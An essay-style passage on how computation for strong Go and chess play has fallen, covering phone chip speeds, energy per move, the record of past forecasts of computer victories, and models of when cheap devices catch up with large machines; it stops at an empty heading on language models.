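The ELF network ran about 150 times as fast on the iPhone XS as on the iPhone 6, which is more than seven doublings in four years. Most of that gain probably came from the Neural Engine, since ordinary progress in chips can't explain a jump that large. The Neural Engine is a part of the chip that does little except the multiplications and additions of neural networks, and apps could use it from the XS onward. In the 2021 posts, Ichikawa put the iPhone 13 Pro's Neural Engine at 15.8 trillion operations a second and its graphics processor at about 2.5 trillion.

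Growth since then has been much slower. The Neural Engine of an iPhone 13 from 2021 processed 1,670 images a second on Geekbench's half-precision image-recognition test, compared with 2,000 for an iPhone 15 Pro from 2023 and 2,990 for an iPhone 17 Pro from 2025. That is a factor of 1.8 in four years, or a doubling about every five years. Each figure comes from a single upload by one owner, but Limeztone's tablets showed similar growth. KataGo's heavy network ran 41% faster on the M4 iPad of 2024 than on the M1 iPad of 2021, and the middle network ran 52% faster.

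Phones' ordinary processors, which matter more for chess, improved more steadily. The phone that ran Pocket Fritz in 2009 had a clock speed of 528 MHz. The iPhone 13's fastest cores run at 3.23 GHz and the iPhone 17 Pro's at 4.26 GHz, which is eight times the speed of the 2009 phone. Each core now also does more per cycle.

Phones can now do as much arithmetic per second as some of the machines in the early AlphaGo experiments. Running KataGo's 40-block network at 200 evaluations a second takes about 7 trillion operations a second, roughly what the eight graphics chips of the single-machine AlphaGo achieved in 2015. Argmax's *iPhone 17 on device inference benchmarks* reports more than 15 trillion operations a second on an iPhone 16 Pro in a speech-recognition task, out of a theoretical 17.5 trillion. Argmax sells software for such tasks, and Go networks may not use the chip as efficiently.

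### Heat, battery and memory

A benchmark that lasts a few seconds overstates how fast a phone can run in a long game, because the chip slows down as it heats up. Wccftech's *Apple's New CoreAI Engine Barely Edges Out Its Own MLX Framework* describes tests with language models in which the iPhone 17 Pro's graphics processor slowed fairly quickly under sustained load, while the Neural Engine kept more of its speed. Heat is somewhat less of a problem for a Go program, because the phone can cool while the opponent thinks.

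Battery life limits play only in slow games. An iPhone 13 Pro's battery holds about 12 watt-hours. If the chip draws 6 watts while searching and the program makes 75 moves, spending a minute on each uses about 7.5 watt-hours, or about 60% of a full charge, not counting the screen. Spending five seconds on each uses about 5%.

Memory speed could matter more as accelerators improve. A 40-block network has about 47 million weights, or 94 megabytes at two bytes each. If the chip had to fetch all of them from memory for every position, evaluating 200 positions a second would mean moving 19 gigabytes a second, a large share of what a phone's memory can deliver. Evaluating positions in batches would let the chip use each fetch for several positions. Ichikawa found in 2019 that batches of eight raised the speed by perhaps 10%, depending on the network, so memory was probably not the main limit on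 phones at the time. Batches can make the search less accurate, because the program has to choose several positions before it knows the result of the first.

### Energy per move

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a professional's brain uses about 1,200 joules in a minute of thought (a joule is one watt for one second). Comparing that with a phone requires a figure for the chip's power. In the 2020 discussion of A Master of Go, Robert Jasiek assumed that the next iPhone chip would run 200 playouts a second at 6.2 watts, or 32 playouts per joule, compared with about 2.5 for a desktop with two high-end graphics cards. Ichikawa doubted that the chip would reach that speed with KataGo. The iPhone 13 Pro reached it a year later, but nobody in the discussion measured its power.

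| Player | Power | Time for the move | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, 2015 | over 40,000 W | 5 s | over 200,000 J |
| AlphaGo Lee, 2016 | about 10,000 W | 5 s | 50,000 J |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | about 800 W | 5 s | 4,000 J |
| Human professional | about 20 W | 60 s | 1,200 J |
| KataGo on an iPhone 13 Pro, 1,000 playouts | about 6 W | 5 s | 30 J |
| The same, 34 playouts | about 6 W | 0.2 s | 1 J |

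The last row is the estimate for Lee Sedol's level, and it implies that the phone needs about a thousandth of the energy that a human player's brain uses. If the number of playouts were off by a factor of six and the power by a factor of two, in either direction, the brain could use anywhere from about 100 to 10,000 times as much energy as the phone.

The comparison overstates the energy the brain spends on choosing a move, because the brain uses nearly as much at rest. If hard thinking adds 5%, a one-minute move takes about 60 extra joules, still well above the phone's one joule. The phone's figure also leaves out the energy used to train the network, which is spread over everyone who uses it.

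## Forecasts made from the trends, and how they turned out

In 1957 Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, predicted that a computer would surpass people at chess within ten years, but it took forty. Simon had almost no results to extrapolate from. By the late 1980s chess programmers had two decades of ratings, and some used them to calculate when a computer would surpass people. Go programmers did the same twenty years later.

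### Chess before Deep Blue

In 1989 Feng-hsiung Hsu, who later designed Deep Blue's chips, plotted the strength of existing chess machines against their speed and estimated what it would take to beat the world champion. Pascutto, in *Trends and Observations in Computer Go*, recalls the graph as a forecast that came true. Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues give the numbers in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (1990). Their machine, Deep Thought, examined 750,000 positions a second and had a rating of about 2,600. They planned a successor that would examine a billion positions a second. Each extra ply took six times the work and had added about 200 points. At that rate, the planned speedup of about 1,300 times would add four plies, or 800 points, for a rating of 3,400. That was 500 points above Kasparov's record rating, and they thought the machine might beat him "perhaps as soon as 1992".

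The French chess writer Pierre Nolot objected that a machine so far ahead would beat the champion by about 24 to 1 in a 25-game match, so it made no sense to speak only of a serious challenge. Alliot (1990) translated the objection for a newsgroup in *Feng's (Deep Thought) article in Scientific American (long)*. Hsu replied there that the 3,400 figure came from "simple minded extrapolation" and that the team had reservations about it.

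Deep Blue won in 1997, five years later than Hsu had hoped and at a fifth of the planned speed. Its 480 chips could in theory examine over a billion positions a second, but coordinating them cut the actual rate to 200 million. Under the rule of 200 rating points a ply, that speed should still have put it about 320 rating points ahead of Kasparov, enough to score five out of six, but it scored three and a half. Six games are too few to measure a rating, but the result fits the later experiments in which each extra ply added less than the one before. Hsu's forecast came true despite this error because the plan had such a large margin.

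*Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993) discusses two other chess forecasts, both from a book by David Levy and Monroe Newborn. The first used ratings alone. In 1986 Levy extended a graph of the best programs' ratings from 1967 to 1985, and it reached the world champion's level in 1994. The second was a poll that asked 43 computer scientists and strong players at the 1989 computer championship when a computer would beat the world champion. Their median answer was about 2000 and their mean was 2005, leaving out those who answered "never". Levy's own answer was 2014, twenty years later than the date from his graph.

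In HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play*, Levy recalls another of his forecasts, an article that correctly named 1997. He deserves little credit for it, because he also named 1994 and 2014 for the same event.

Robert Hyatt, the author of Crafty, had given the year 2000 in the poll. By 1993 he had moved his estimate to between 2010 and 2020, because his program could not evaluate whether an isolated passed pawn would win the game or be lost. He was right that this was hard to program, but Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, before any program could evaluate positions as well as a champion.

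### Hsu's plan for Go

In IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007), Hsu predicted that somebody could build a Go machine of world-champion level within ten years, using the same brute-force search as Deep Blue. The machine would look 12 plies ahead in every line, as Deep Blue had. Alpha-beta pruning reduces the number of moves that effectively count at each ply to its square root, and Hsu expected null-move pruning to reduce it further, to about the fourth root. In null-move pruning, the program lets the opponent move twice in a row and abandons the line if a shallow search shows that the program's own position is still good. The fourth root of Go's 250 moves is about 4, and the square root of chess's 38 is about 6, so a 12-ply search of Go would be no larger than Deep Blue's search of chess.

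The remaining problem was evaluation. To decide which stones are alive, Hsu thought a program might need to search between 1,000 and a million further positions at the end of each line. The machine therefore had to be up to a million times as fast as Deep Blue, and he got there in three steps:

- A single modern chip could be over 100 times as fast as the whole of Deep Blue.
- A machine with 480 such chips would gain another factor of 100, allowing for losses in coordination.
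- Ten years of progress in chipmaking would supply the last factor of 100.

The result was more than 100 trillion positions a second, though Hsu's gut feeling was that one trillion would be enough.

Hsu got the date right, since AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and Ke Jie in 2017, but he got the method wrong. AlphaGo Fan evaluated roughly 50,000 positions a second with its networks, about one two-billionth of the 100 trillion Hsu had calculated. A critic of his article wrote in *Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force?* that Monte Carlo search was obviously the most promising direction, and AlphaGo did use it. Hsu's correct date is weak evidence for his way of forecasting, because no machine of 2017 would have been fast enough if programs had needed the speed he calculated.

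### The 32-year estimate

In August 2008 MoGo, running on a supercomputer, beat the professional Myungwan Kim (8 dan) with a handicap of nine stones. Robert Hearn, a researcher at Dartmouth College, then made a rough calculation of when a program would beat Kim without a handicap, and later posted it to the mailing list for Go programmers:

1. One of MoGo's programmers had said that the program won 63% of its games against a copy of itself with half the computation.
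2. Hearn took a 63% score to be worth half a stone, so one stone required two doublings, or four times the computation.
3. Computers doubled in speed every two years, so each stone would take four years.
4. Kim thought that a game at eight stones would be hard for MoGo, which left eight stones to gain.

Eight stones at four years each is 32 years, which put the date at 2040. A program reached that level in under eight.

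The least certain number in the calculation is the value of a stone. By the Elo formula, a 63% score corresponds to a lead of 92 points, so Hearn's stone was worth about 185. The forecast falls to 18 years if a stone is worth 106 Elo, the European federation's value at 1 dan, and rises to 40 years if it is worth 230, the value Silver and colleagues used for KGS. Hearn also knew that gains measured in self-play might not hold against other opponents or continue indefinitely, and both problems would have made the true time longer.

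Hardware progress was slow by this measure, so none of this explains why the forecast was wrong. Between August 2008 and March 2016, processors doubled in speed about four times, which accounts for two of the eight stones. The other six came from better software and more money, both of which the calculation held fixed. Hearn expected better Monte Carlo methods, but guessed that they would shorten the 32 years by perhaps a decade.

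Large companies had begun to pay for Go research. According to Brundage, a few amateurs had written the early programs, while AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20 people. Computer-go.info also lists Facebook and the Japanese company Dwango among the new sponsors, and adds that an individual could by then rent a thousand processors for two hours. MoGo had already played on a supercomputer, so the money probably helped more by paying for programmers and for training networks than by buying bigger machines to play on.

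Hearn could have forecast nearly the right date from the same match by ignoring computation. Grace estimated that Go programs had been gaining about one stone a year for decades, and at that rate they would have gained the eight stones by 2016.

### Forecasts from ranks and from experts

In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, extended the trend in the strength of Go programs and predicted that they would pass the best humans in four years. Brundage counts this forecast as one year off.

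*Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) lists the program Zen's rank on the KGS server as 1 dan in 2009, 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012, a gain of four ranks in three years. If a top professional equals an amateur 9 dan, as computer-go.info assumes, Zen was four ranks short in 2012 and at that rate would have caught up in 2015.

Zen did not keep up that pace. In two forum polls from the period, people voted on when a program would hold the next rank on KGS, and most expected the trend to continue. In June 2011, 19 of 30 voters in *Computers reach 5d on KGS* (2011) expected a program to hold 6 dan within a year, and Zen reached it in nine months. In March 2012, 22 of 27 voters in *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (2012) expected 7 dan within two years, but Zen took nearly four and held the rank only briefly. These polls are the closest thing to a forecasting-platform question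 about Go programs before AlphaGo, and no platform appears to have had a question about when a phone would beat a professional.

Yamashita's forecast was partly lucky, because progress slowed after 2012 and then jumped when programs adopted neural networks. *CGOS max rating graph* (Yamashita, 2020) shows the jump on another server, but it has no ratings for the slow years because that server was closed from 2012 to 2015. Brundage concedes that Yamashita would probably have predicted a later date if he had redone the calculation in early 2015.

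Most experts expected strong Go programs to take much longer. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, guessed that a program would need perhaps ten more years to beat a professional without a handicap, though he said he did not like making predictions. AlphaGo did it in 2015. Levy had been predicting that programs would not reach world-champion level until about 2035, because strong Go players often could not explain why a move was good and so could not tell programmers what to write. Neural networks avoided this problem by learning directly from the moves.

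After AlphaGo's first result, Google's *AlphaGo* (2016) stated that experts had expected such a result to take at least another ten years, and Conn (2016), in *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?*, wrote that most AI researchers had expected it to take close to a decade. Brundage disputes that this was ever a consensus, because nobody had surveyed experts carefully. In early 2015 he asked Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of poker, and Bowling predicted superhuman Go within five years.

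Bets are better evidence of what people believed, because they risked money on them. The programmer Darren Cook bet John Tromp, an amateur of about 1 dan, $1,000 that a program would beat Tromp by 2010. *Zen19 is now at 5-dan in Go* (2012) reports that Tromp won the 2010 match by four games to none. He lost a rematch to Zen by three games to one in January 2012, about a year after Cook's deadline.

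### Brundage's forecast for the match with Lee Sedol

Brundage made the last of these forecasts on the eve of the match. DeepMind had tested AlphaGo at two seconds a move on different numbers of graphics chips. Brundage extended the resulting curve of rating against chips to the equivalent of five minutes a move, which gave a rating of about 3,500, roughly Lee's level.

Five minutes is 150 times two seconds, or a little over seven doublings. The largest machine in the tests had a rating of 3,168, so the forecast implies a gain of about 46 points per doubling, close to what the large clusters had gained in practice. But the players had less than five minutes a move. With two hours each for a game of perhaps 150 moves, they had about a minute and a half, which lowers the estimate to about 3,420 at the same rate.

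The curve alone therefore predicted a nearly even match. Brundage gave AlphaGo a very good chance because DeepMind had also been improving the software for five months and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, seemed confident. Other experts were less sure. Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* reported that some thought Lee might still win, and Stuart Russell, an AI professor at Berkeley, told Conn he could not confidently say that human supremacy would last much longer.

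AlphaGo won by four games to one. DeepMind later gave the winning version a rating of 3,739 with only five seconds a move, well above Brundage's figure for five minutes. Extending the hardware curve gave too low an answer, as it had in Hearn's forecast, because it left out the new software.

### A formula for portable devices

The same reasoning can estimate when a phone or laptop will match a large machine. Suppose that reaching some level of play takes G times as much computation per second as the device can do today. Let h be the number of times the device's speed doubles each year, and s the number of times better software halves the computation needed. After t years the gap has shrunk by a factor of 2^((h+s)t), so it closes after

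t = log2(G) / (h + s).

A 1,000-fold gap is about ten doublings. If hardware speed doubles 0.4 times a year, as it did for good desktop processors in Hippke's figures for chess, faster chips alone would close the gap in about 25 years. If software also halves the computation needed 0.5 times a year, the wait falls to about 11 years. The formula is much more sensitive to the rates than to the gap. With both rates included, a tenfold error in the gap changes the answer by less than four years.

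Hearn's estimate is a special case of the formula. Eight stones at two doublings each make 16 doublings, so G = 65,536. With h = 0.5 and s = 0, the formula gives 32 years. For it to give the actual date, software and spending together would have had to supply about 1.6 halvings a year, more than three times hardware's contribution.

In chess, a software rate of about 0.5 doublings a year holds up reasonably well. A blogger's PC examined 4.5 million positions a second in 2006, according to *Thanks For Ruining Another Game Forever, Computers*, so it would have had to be 44 times faster to match Deep Blue using the same methods. But Hippke found that ordinary PC programs reached Kasparov's level around 2006, so better software had made up that factor of 44, or five and a half doublings, in nine years. That is 0.6 doublings a year. The comparison is rough because the two machines did different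 amounts of work per position.

### Testing the formula on AlphaGo

A forecaster in March 2016 could have used these chess rates to predict when a portable device would match AlphaGo. The fastest iPad of that month was later able to run the ELF network ten times a second, which takes about 0.17 trillion operations a second. AlphaGo Lee's 48 TPUs could do up to 4,400 trillion a second, or 440 trillion if they ran at a tenth of their capacity. The gap was between 2,600-fold and 26,000-fold, or 11.3 to 14.7 doublings. Giving the device a minute a move instead of five seconds reduces the gap by 3.6 doublings.

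| Goal for the device | Gap in doublings | Forecast at 0.9 a year | Estimated actual date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee Sedol's level, one minute a move | 7.8 to 11.1 | late 2024 to mid-2028 | November 2018 (tablet) |
| Lee Sedol's level, five seconds a move | 11.3 to 14.7 | late 2028 to mid-2032 | late 2020 (laptop), by 2022 (phone) |

The actual dates are estimates. The tablet date is based on the speed of the first app to run ELF. The laptop date is based on Apple's M1 chip, which can evaluate about 1,850 positions in five seconds with KataGo's 20-block network. A KataGo network about as strong as the best of 2019 needs 1,600 playouts to rate slightly above Lee.

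Matches with ordinary programs also suggest rapid progress. Uberdude reported in *Zen beats pro with 2 stones handicap, another at EGC?* that in mid-2016 the commercial version of Zen still needed a two-stone handicap to beat a 6-dan professional. The match list on computer-go.info shows Zen and two other programs playing professionals without a handicap in 2017. In about 2018, Pascutto wrote that anyone with a personal computer might have a professional-level sparring partner.

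The forecasts were at least six years too late, and the waits they predicted were roughly two to four times as long as the actual one. Part of the error comes from using AlphaGo Lee as the target, since it was about 240 points stronger than Lee. At 160 points per doubling, correcting for this brings the forecasts forward by less than two years. Most of the error comes from underestimating the rates of improvement. Between the 2016 iPad and the 2021 iPhone 13 Pro, the speed of portable devices at running Go networks doubled about once a year, largely because of the Neural Engine. The computation needed for Lee's level halved 1.6 to 2.1 times a year.

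With those rates, the formula gives the second half of 2020 for play at five seconds a move, which is close to the estimated dates. This agreement shows only that the arithmetic is consistent, because the software rate comes from comparing AlphaGo Lee with the KataGo of 2022, and nobody could have known it in 2016. Forecasts based on past rates are most likely to be wrong just after a new method appears, when there is the most wasted computation left to remove.

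### The debate over equal energy

Some people refused to count AlphaGo's victories because it used so much more power than its opponents. In January 2016 a commenter on Slashdot's *Computer Beats Go Champion* asked to be woken when a computer could beat a human champion on 100 watts or less, about what a human body uses. The forum member hydrogenpi7 made the longest case for this view in 2017, in *Will AI ever beat humans at Go with energy parity?* He or she calculated that AlphaGo had used 1,600 times as much power as Lee Sedol and predicted that a program would need "a very long time (if ever)" to beat top professionals on equal energy.

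The calculation allows 100 watts for each of 1,202 processors and 250 watts for each of 176 graphics chips, a total of 164,000 watts, and divides that by the 100 watts a human body uses. But those chips were in the machine that beat Fan Hui. The TPUs used against Lee were rated at about 10,000 watts, which is 100 times the power of a human body and 500 times that of a brain.

Others in the thread disagreed about what to count. One argued that the brain can't work without the rest of the body, so the human should be counted as using at least 100 watts, and the computer as using everything it draws from the socket. Another, uPWarrior, thought programs had reached parity about three months earlier, when AlphaGo Master won its 60 online games on a single machine. A European 5 dan replied that those games were too fast to mean anything, and that a motivated professional with enough time would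 win.

uPWarrior was probably right under the terms of hydrogenpi7's original post, which allowed a program to use a powerful machine if its thinking time was cut until both sides used the same energy. Master's four TPUs use as much energy in a second and a half as a brain does in a minute. Cutting Master's thinking time from five seconds to one and a half would lower its rating of 4,858 by perhaps 280 points, leaving it far above any human. This comparison leaves out the energy used by the rest of Master's computer, but counting the human's whole body would allow Master five times as much energy. AlphaGo also beat Ke Jie in a slow match that May, which addresses the objection about fast games.

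The stricter test, in which the computer may never draw more power than a brain, took a little longer to meet. A phone chip draws less power than a brain. By the estimates above, portable devices could match Lee from late 2018 with a minute a move, so the predicted "very long time" turned out to be less than two years.

### Extrapolation against expert judgment

Brundage argues that forecasts based on models generally beat intuition and that the few people who extrapolated Go's progress "weren't that far off". The wider record is less clear. The errors below are measured from 1997 for chess and 2016 for Go.

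| Forecast | Basis | Date given | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy, 1986, chess | trend in ratings | 1994 | 3 years early |
| 43 experts, 1989, chess | judgment | 2000 (median) | 3 years late |
| Hsu and colleagues, 1990, chess | speed and strength | 1992 at the earliest | 5 years early |
| Hyatt, 1993, chess | judgment | 2010–2020 | 13 to 23 years late |
| Levy, before 2016, Go | judgment | about 2035 | 19 years late |
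| Hsu, 2007, Go | speed and search depth | by 2017 | right date, wrong method |
| Hearn, 2008, Go | computation per stone | 2040 | 24 years late |
| Hearn, 2008, Go | intuition | about 2018 | 2 years late |
| Yamashita, 2011, Go | trend in strength | 2015 | 1 year early |
| Coulom, 2014, Go | judgment | about 2024 | 8 years late |
| Bowling, 2015, Go | judgment | by 2020 | right |

The worst forecast in the table is Hearn's 32 years, which he got by extrapolation. He wrote that this seemed surprisingly long and that ten years felt more reasonable. His ten-year guess was far more accurate, probably because it made some allowance for new ideas, which the extrapolation left out.

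The accuracy of the forecasts depended most on which quantity people extrapolated. Levy's graph and Yamashita's trend followed playing strength, which faster hardware, better software and larger budgets had all raised, and both forecasts were accurate to within three years. Hearn extrapolated only computation. Forecasters can extrapolate a trend in strength without knowing why programs improve, although the trend doesn't show the reasons.

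The experts whose forecasts were furthest off had a specific obstacle in mind. Hyatt could not get a program to judge a passed pawn, and Levy could not see how anyone would turn a Go player's sense of good shape into rules. Both knew the difficulty well, but the winning programs did not have to solve it. Asking many experts seems to help, since the median of the 43 chess forecasts was as accurate as Levy's graph.

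A table like this can't settle the question. It covers only two events, so the forecasts for each game tend to be wrong for the same reasons. People also remember an extrapolation such as Yamashita's because it came out nearly right. The two KGS polls help correct for that selective memory. Most voters in both polls expected the trend to continue, and they were right once and wrong once.

Brundage proposed forecasting progress separately for different levels of effort, data and hardware. That would have helped with Go, where the arrival of a large company changed the pace more than any trend in chips did. According to Alex Champandard, experts at a game-AI gathering about a year before AlphaGo's first match generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress in Go.

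## Reasons for the trends to continue or stop

The accuracy of the forecasts depended mostly on which quantity people extrapolated, and the outlook also depends on which quantity is considered. Programs have grown stronger, a fixed level of play needs less computation, and that computation costs less money and uses less energy. These trends can end decades apart. The best checkers program already never loses, so it can't improve its result against perfect play, but a programmer could still write a smaller program that never loses. If chips stopped improving, better software could still reduce the computation a phone needs to play like a professional.

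### The outlook for chips

The most thorough recent figures are for data-center chips. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, collected the specifications of 102 graphics chips released up to 2025 and fitted an exponential trend to each quantity. The operations in the table are on 16-bit numbers, which neural networks commonly use.

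| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second, per chip | 62% | 1.4 years |
| Operations per second, per watt (best chip of each year) | 55% | 1.6 years |
| Operations per second, per dollar | 41% | 2.0 years |
| Memory speed, per chip | 23% | 3.4 years |
| Price of a chip | 15% | 5.0 years |
| Memory speed, per dollar | 8% | 9 years |

Part of this growth came from changes that chipmakers can make only once. NVIDIA added hardware for 16-bit arithmetic in 2016 and Tensor Cores, circuits specialized for multiplying tables of numbers, in 2017. Together they raised 16-bit speed about tenfold. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticize estimates that count the later moves to 8-bit and 4-bit numbers as steady progress, because chipmakers can't keep halving the length of a number.

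Phones got a similar boost from the Neural Engine, but since 2021 their speed at running neural networks has doubled only about every five years. The data-center rates are therefore probably too optimistic for phones. Those rates are also based on theoretical peak speeds, and they matter little for Stockfish, which runs on ordinary processors.

Memory speed per dollar has hardly grown. Go networks are small enough that memory was not the main limit on running them on phones in 2019, but it might limit a developer who wanted to replace search with a much larger network.

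Thompson and colleagues argue that slower chip progress would make further gains in strength very expensive, because every additional 100 Elo points multiplies the computation needed by the same factor. At their slope of 242 Elo per tenfold increase in computation, that factor is 2.6. As long as computation per dollar grows 41% a year, someone with a constant budget can afford 2.6 times as much computation in just under three years. If prices stopped falling, playing 100 points stronger would cost 2.6 times as much as today's play, and playing 500 points stronger would cost 116 times as much. At the top of the chess range, where doubling the computation adds only 25 points, a gain of 100 points takes 16 times the computation, or about eight years of falling prices at the same 41% rate.

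This argument applies only to strength that comes from hardware. If chips stopped improving, phones could still play at the level they have already reached. Thompson and colleagues' cost data also show that people may stop paying for more hardware while it is still getting cheaper. The cost of the machines that played top-level chess peaked in 1996 and 1997, with Deep Blue, and then fell. Once a computer could beat the champion, most owners valued a cheaper machine more than a stronger one.

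### Perfect play and draws

No program can play better than perfectly, however much computing power it has. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved by computer that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. In 2023 Hiroki Takizawa reported the same result for Othello. Nobody has solved chess or full-board Go.

Chess is probably a draw with perfect play too, and the top programs' results fit that. On a hobbyist's rating list from February 2026, *scct unofficial 5* (2026), Stockfish 18 drew 73% of its games against opponents that were on average 60 points weaker. Its rating of 3,803 was three points above Stockfish 17's, and each rating has a margin of error of about 5 points.

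With so many draws, the distance to perfect play may look short on the Elo scale. Suppose a perfect player drew 73% of its games against Stockfish 18 and won the rest. It would score 63.5%, a lead of only 96 Elo points. With 90% draws, the lead would be 35 points. Nobody knows the true percentage of draws, and it depends on the openings. Pohl's lopsided openings lead to fewer draws, but ratings based on them also have a limit, because every position has a fixed result under perfect play.

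In *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, Friedel (2026) puts the limit at about 4,000 Elo. He co-founded the chess software company ChessBase, but the number is a guess. He gives no calculation, and much of the article is a conversation in which ChatGPT reconstructs his reasoning. A reader replied with an estimate of 3,800, made around 2010 by extrapolating the rise in draws as games got longer and programs got stronger. The reader added that 3,700 might be more accurate. Stockfish 18 is already above both of the reader's numbers on the hobbyist's list, but that isn't evidence that it plays perfectly, because each list has its own scale.

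Reaching the limit of playing strength would not stop the fall in the computation needed. Recent versions of Stockfish have gained few rating points in ordinary games, but its developers report that Stockfish 17 needs a sixth of the time Stockfish 14 did for analysis of about the same quality.

### How little computation might be enough

Nobody knows how little computation professional-level play requires. A program that plays at that level shows that the minimum is no higher than the amount it used, but the minimum could be far lower.

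*Could a modern chess engine on a Pentium have defeated Kasparov* (Carlini, 2026) is the best recent demonstration in chess. Carlini bought an old computer rather than slowing down a modern one. It had 64 MB of memory and a 200 MHz Pentium Pro, a processor that went on sale in November 1995. He ran Stockfish on it, and also Crafty, in its 1996 version and with modern methods added.

| Program | Computer | Elo, 1 second a move | Elo, 10 seconds a move |
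|---|---|---|---|
| Crafty of 1996 | Pentium Pro | 1,999 | 2,383 |
| Crafty with modern methods | Pentium Pro | 2,718 | 2,974 |
| Stockfish, direct port | Pentium Pro | 2,496 | 2,940 |
| Stockfish, tuned to the chip | Pentium Pro | 2,846 | 3,109 |
| Crafty of 1996 | modern Ryzen 7 | 2,614 | – |

The ratings have margins of error of 34 to 97 points. With one second a move, the tuned Stockfish rated about level with Kasparov's peak of 2,851. With 30 seconds it reached 3,180, and Carlini extrapolates to about 3,300 at the pace of a championship game. Unlike Hippke's estimates for old computers, Carlini's ratings include the effect of the computers' small memories, but they may still not carry over exactly to games against people.

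Fitting the program to the machine made a large difference. At one second a move, the direct port of Stockfish was weaker than the modernized Crafty, although Stockfish is the best program on modern computers. Tuning Stockfish to the Pentium Pro added 350 points. The direct port gained 444 points when given ten times as long, so it would have needed about six seconds a move to play as well as the tuned version did in one.

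Few programmers have a reason to look for savings like this. Stockfish's developers judge a change by automatic test games, and they sometimes accept one that helps only when the program can search a lot. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260510-0949* (2026) records a change that gained about 2 Elo points in 44,360 very long games. It lost 1.5 points, give or take 1.5, in 55,742 short games, but the developers adopted it anyway. One such loss is trivial, but a long series of them would make the program worse on slow machines.

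Some work does help small devices. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260529-1705* (2026), another change that month made Stockfish 1% faster on Apple's M1 chip, which is similar in design to a phone chip.

### Chess programs written by AI

Carlini directed language models to write the code for his experiment. Tuning a chess program to a thirty-year-old processor now takes little enough work that someone might do it for fun, and the work involved was the main reason nobody had done it before. AI may therefore reduce the computation needed for strong play on neglected machines, even if it doesn't make the best program stronger.

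It has also made respectable new programs quick to build. *Sable 1.6* (Dylan, 2026) presents an engine that took about a week to build with AI assistance and has its own small neural network. Dylan estimates its strength at about 3,200 on the CCRL scale. Another forum member's test gave 3,356, but that tester set the scale from the midpoint of a range of Stockfish ratings found through Google, so the higher figure is weak evidence.

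Agents working with less guidance have done worse. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) describes agents that wrote chess engines in many programming languages. The agents claimed ratings that leveled off at around 2,000 to 2,200 for engines in mainstream languages and 1,000 to 1,600 for engines in older or specialized ones. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), models searched for methods that work across many games. Their chess programs scored zero against Stockfish set to a middle skill level and 20,000 nodes a move.

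There is much less evidence that AI can improve the best program. According to Matovic's *YATT*, the programmer Jost Triller had language models propose roughly 500 changes to Stockfish in 2025. A few passed the project's test in short games, and one of those also passed the test in longer games. Up to 5% of changes that have no effect pass the short-game test, so some of the passes may have been luck, though passing both tests is better evidence. Models have improved a great deal since then, so one success in 500 probably understates what they could do now. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how many Elo points AI agents added to Stockfish in 2026.

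### When cheap computers catch up with expensive ones

Whether a phone can catch up with a much larger computer depends on how one measures strength. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, work this out for AI systems in general, with games as one example. Two systems start with the same amount of computation, C₀. The cheap system's computation grows by a factor a each year, thanks to better chips and software that everyone can use. The expensive system's grows by a larger factor b, because its owner also spends more every year. If P(C) is the performance that computation C produces, the gap after t years is

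P(b^t · C₀) − P(a^t · C₀), where b > a > 1.

For any P that changes smoothly and never falls as C rises, Fogelson and colleagues prove two results:

- If P has an upper bound, the gap shrinks to zero.
- If P has no upper bound, the gap shrinks to zero exactly when P(C) / log log C shrinks to zero as C grows. (This also assumes that the slope of P, plotted against log log C, eventually only rises or only falls.)

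If the measure of performance P is bounded, both systems approach the same ceiling, because their computation grows without limit. If P is unbounded, the borderline for catching up is P = log log C, which grows so slowly that squaring the computation adds only a constant amount. At that borderline, the gap between the systems settles at log(log b / log a), so the system with less computation catches up only on unbounded measures that grow even more slowly.

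A program's score against a human champion can't exceed 100%. Its Elo rating has no limit if every tenfold increase in computation, C, keeps adding g points, and the rating then grows far faster than log log C. If two programs start level and their computation is multiplied each year by a for the cheap one and b for the expensive one, the Elo gap after t years is g·t·log10(b/a), which increases every year when b is greater than a. In the following example, both programs start level with a human champion, g is 242, and computation grows by 40% a year for the cheap program and by 180% for the expensive one.

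| Years | Elo gap between the programs | Cheap program's score against the champion | Expensive program's score | Gap in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 364 | 73% | 96% | 22 points |
| 10 | 728 | 88% | 99.8% | 11 points |
| 20 | 1,457 | 98% | over 99.99% | 2 points |

When a small and a large computer play the same opponent, the Elo gap between them keeps growing, but the gap between their scores widens at first and then closes. Chess is now well past that point against human players. A phone and a supercomputer would both beat Magnus Carlsen almost every time, so someone who only wants to beat him gains almost nothing from the supercomputer.

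The figures in the Elo column hold only if g stays constant, but the experiments show that it falls. If ratings level off as play approaches perfection, Elo also has an upper limit, and the gap closes on both measures. Under the rule that Laskos fitted to Houdini, for example, squaring the number of nodes that two programs each search halves the stronger one's lead.

Fogelson and colleagues suggest that in a game without draws, strength against a fixed opponent might rise forever. I doubt this can be literally true of Go. The game is finite, so perfect play exists, and even an opponent who moves at random has a tiny chance of playing perfectly from the winning side. Strength against that opponent therefore has a ceiling, but it may be so high that programs stay below it for as long as anyone cares about the difference.

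The result does not cover rewards that depend on rank. A tournament prize goes to the stronger program however small its lead, so an owner who wants to win still has a reason to buy more computing power. The result also requires the cheap system's computation to keep growing. If chips and software both stopped improving, a cheap system that was behind would stay behind. If growth only slowed from exponential to a power of time, such as t², the gap on a bounded measure would still close, but later.

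### The comparison with language models

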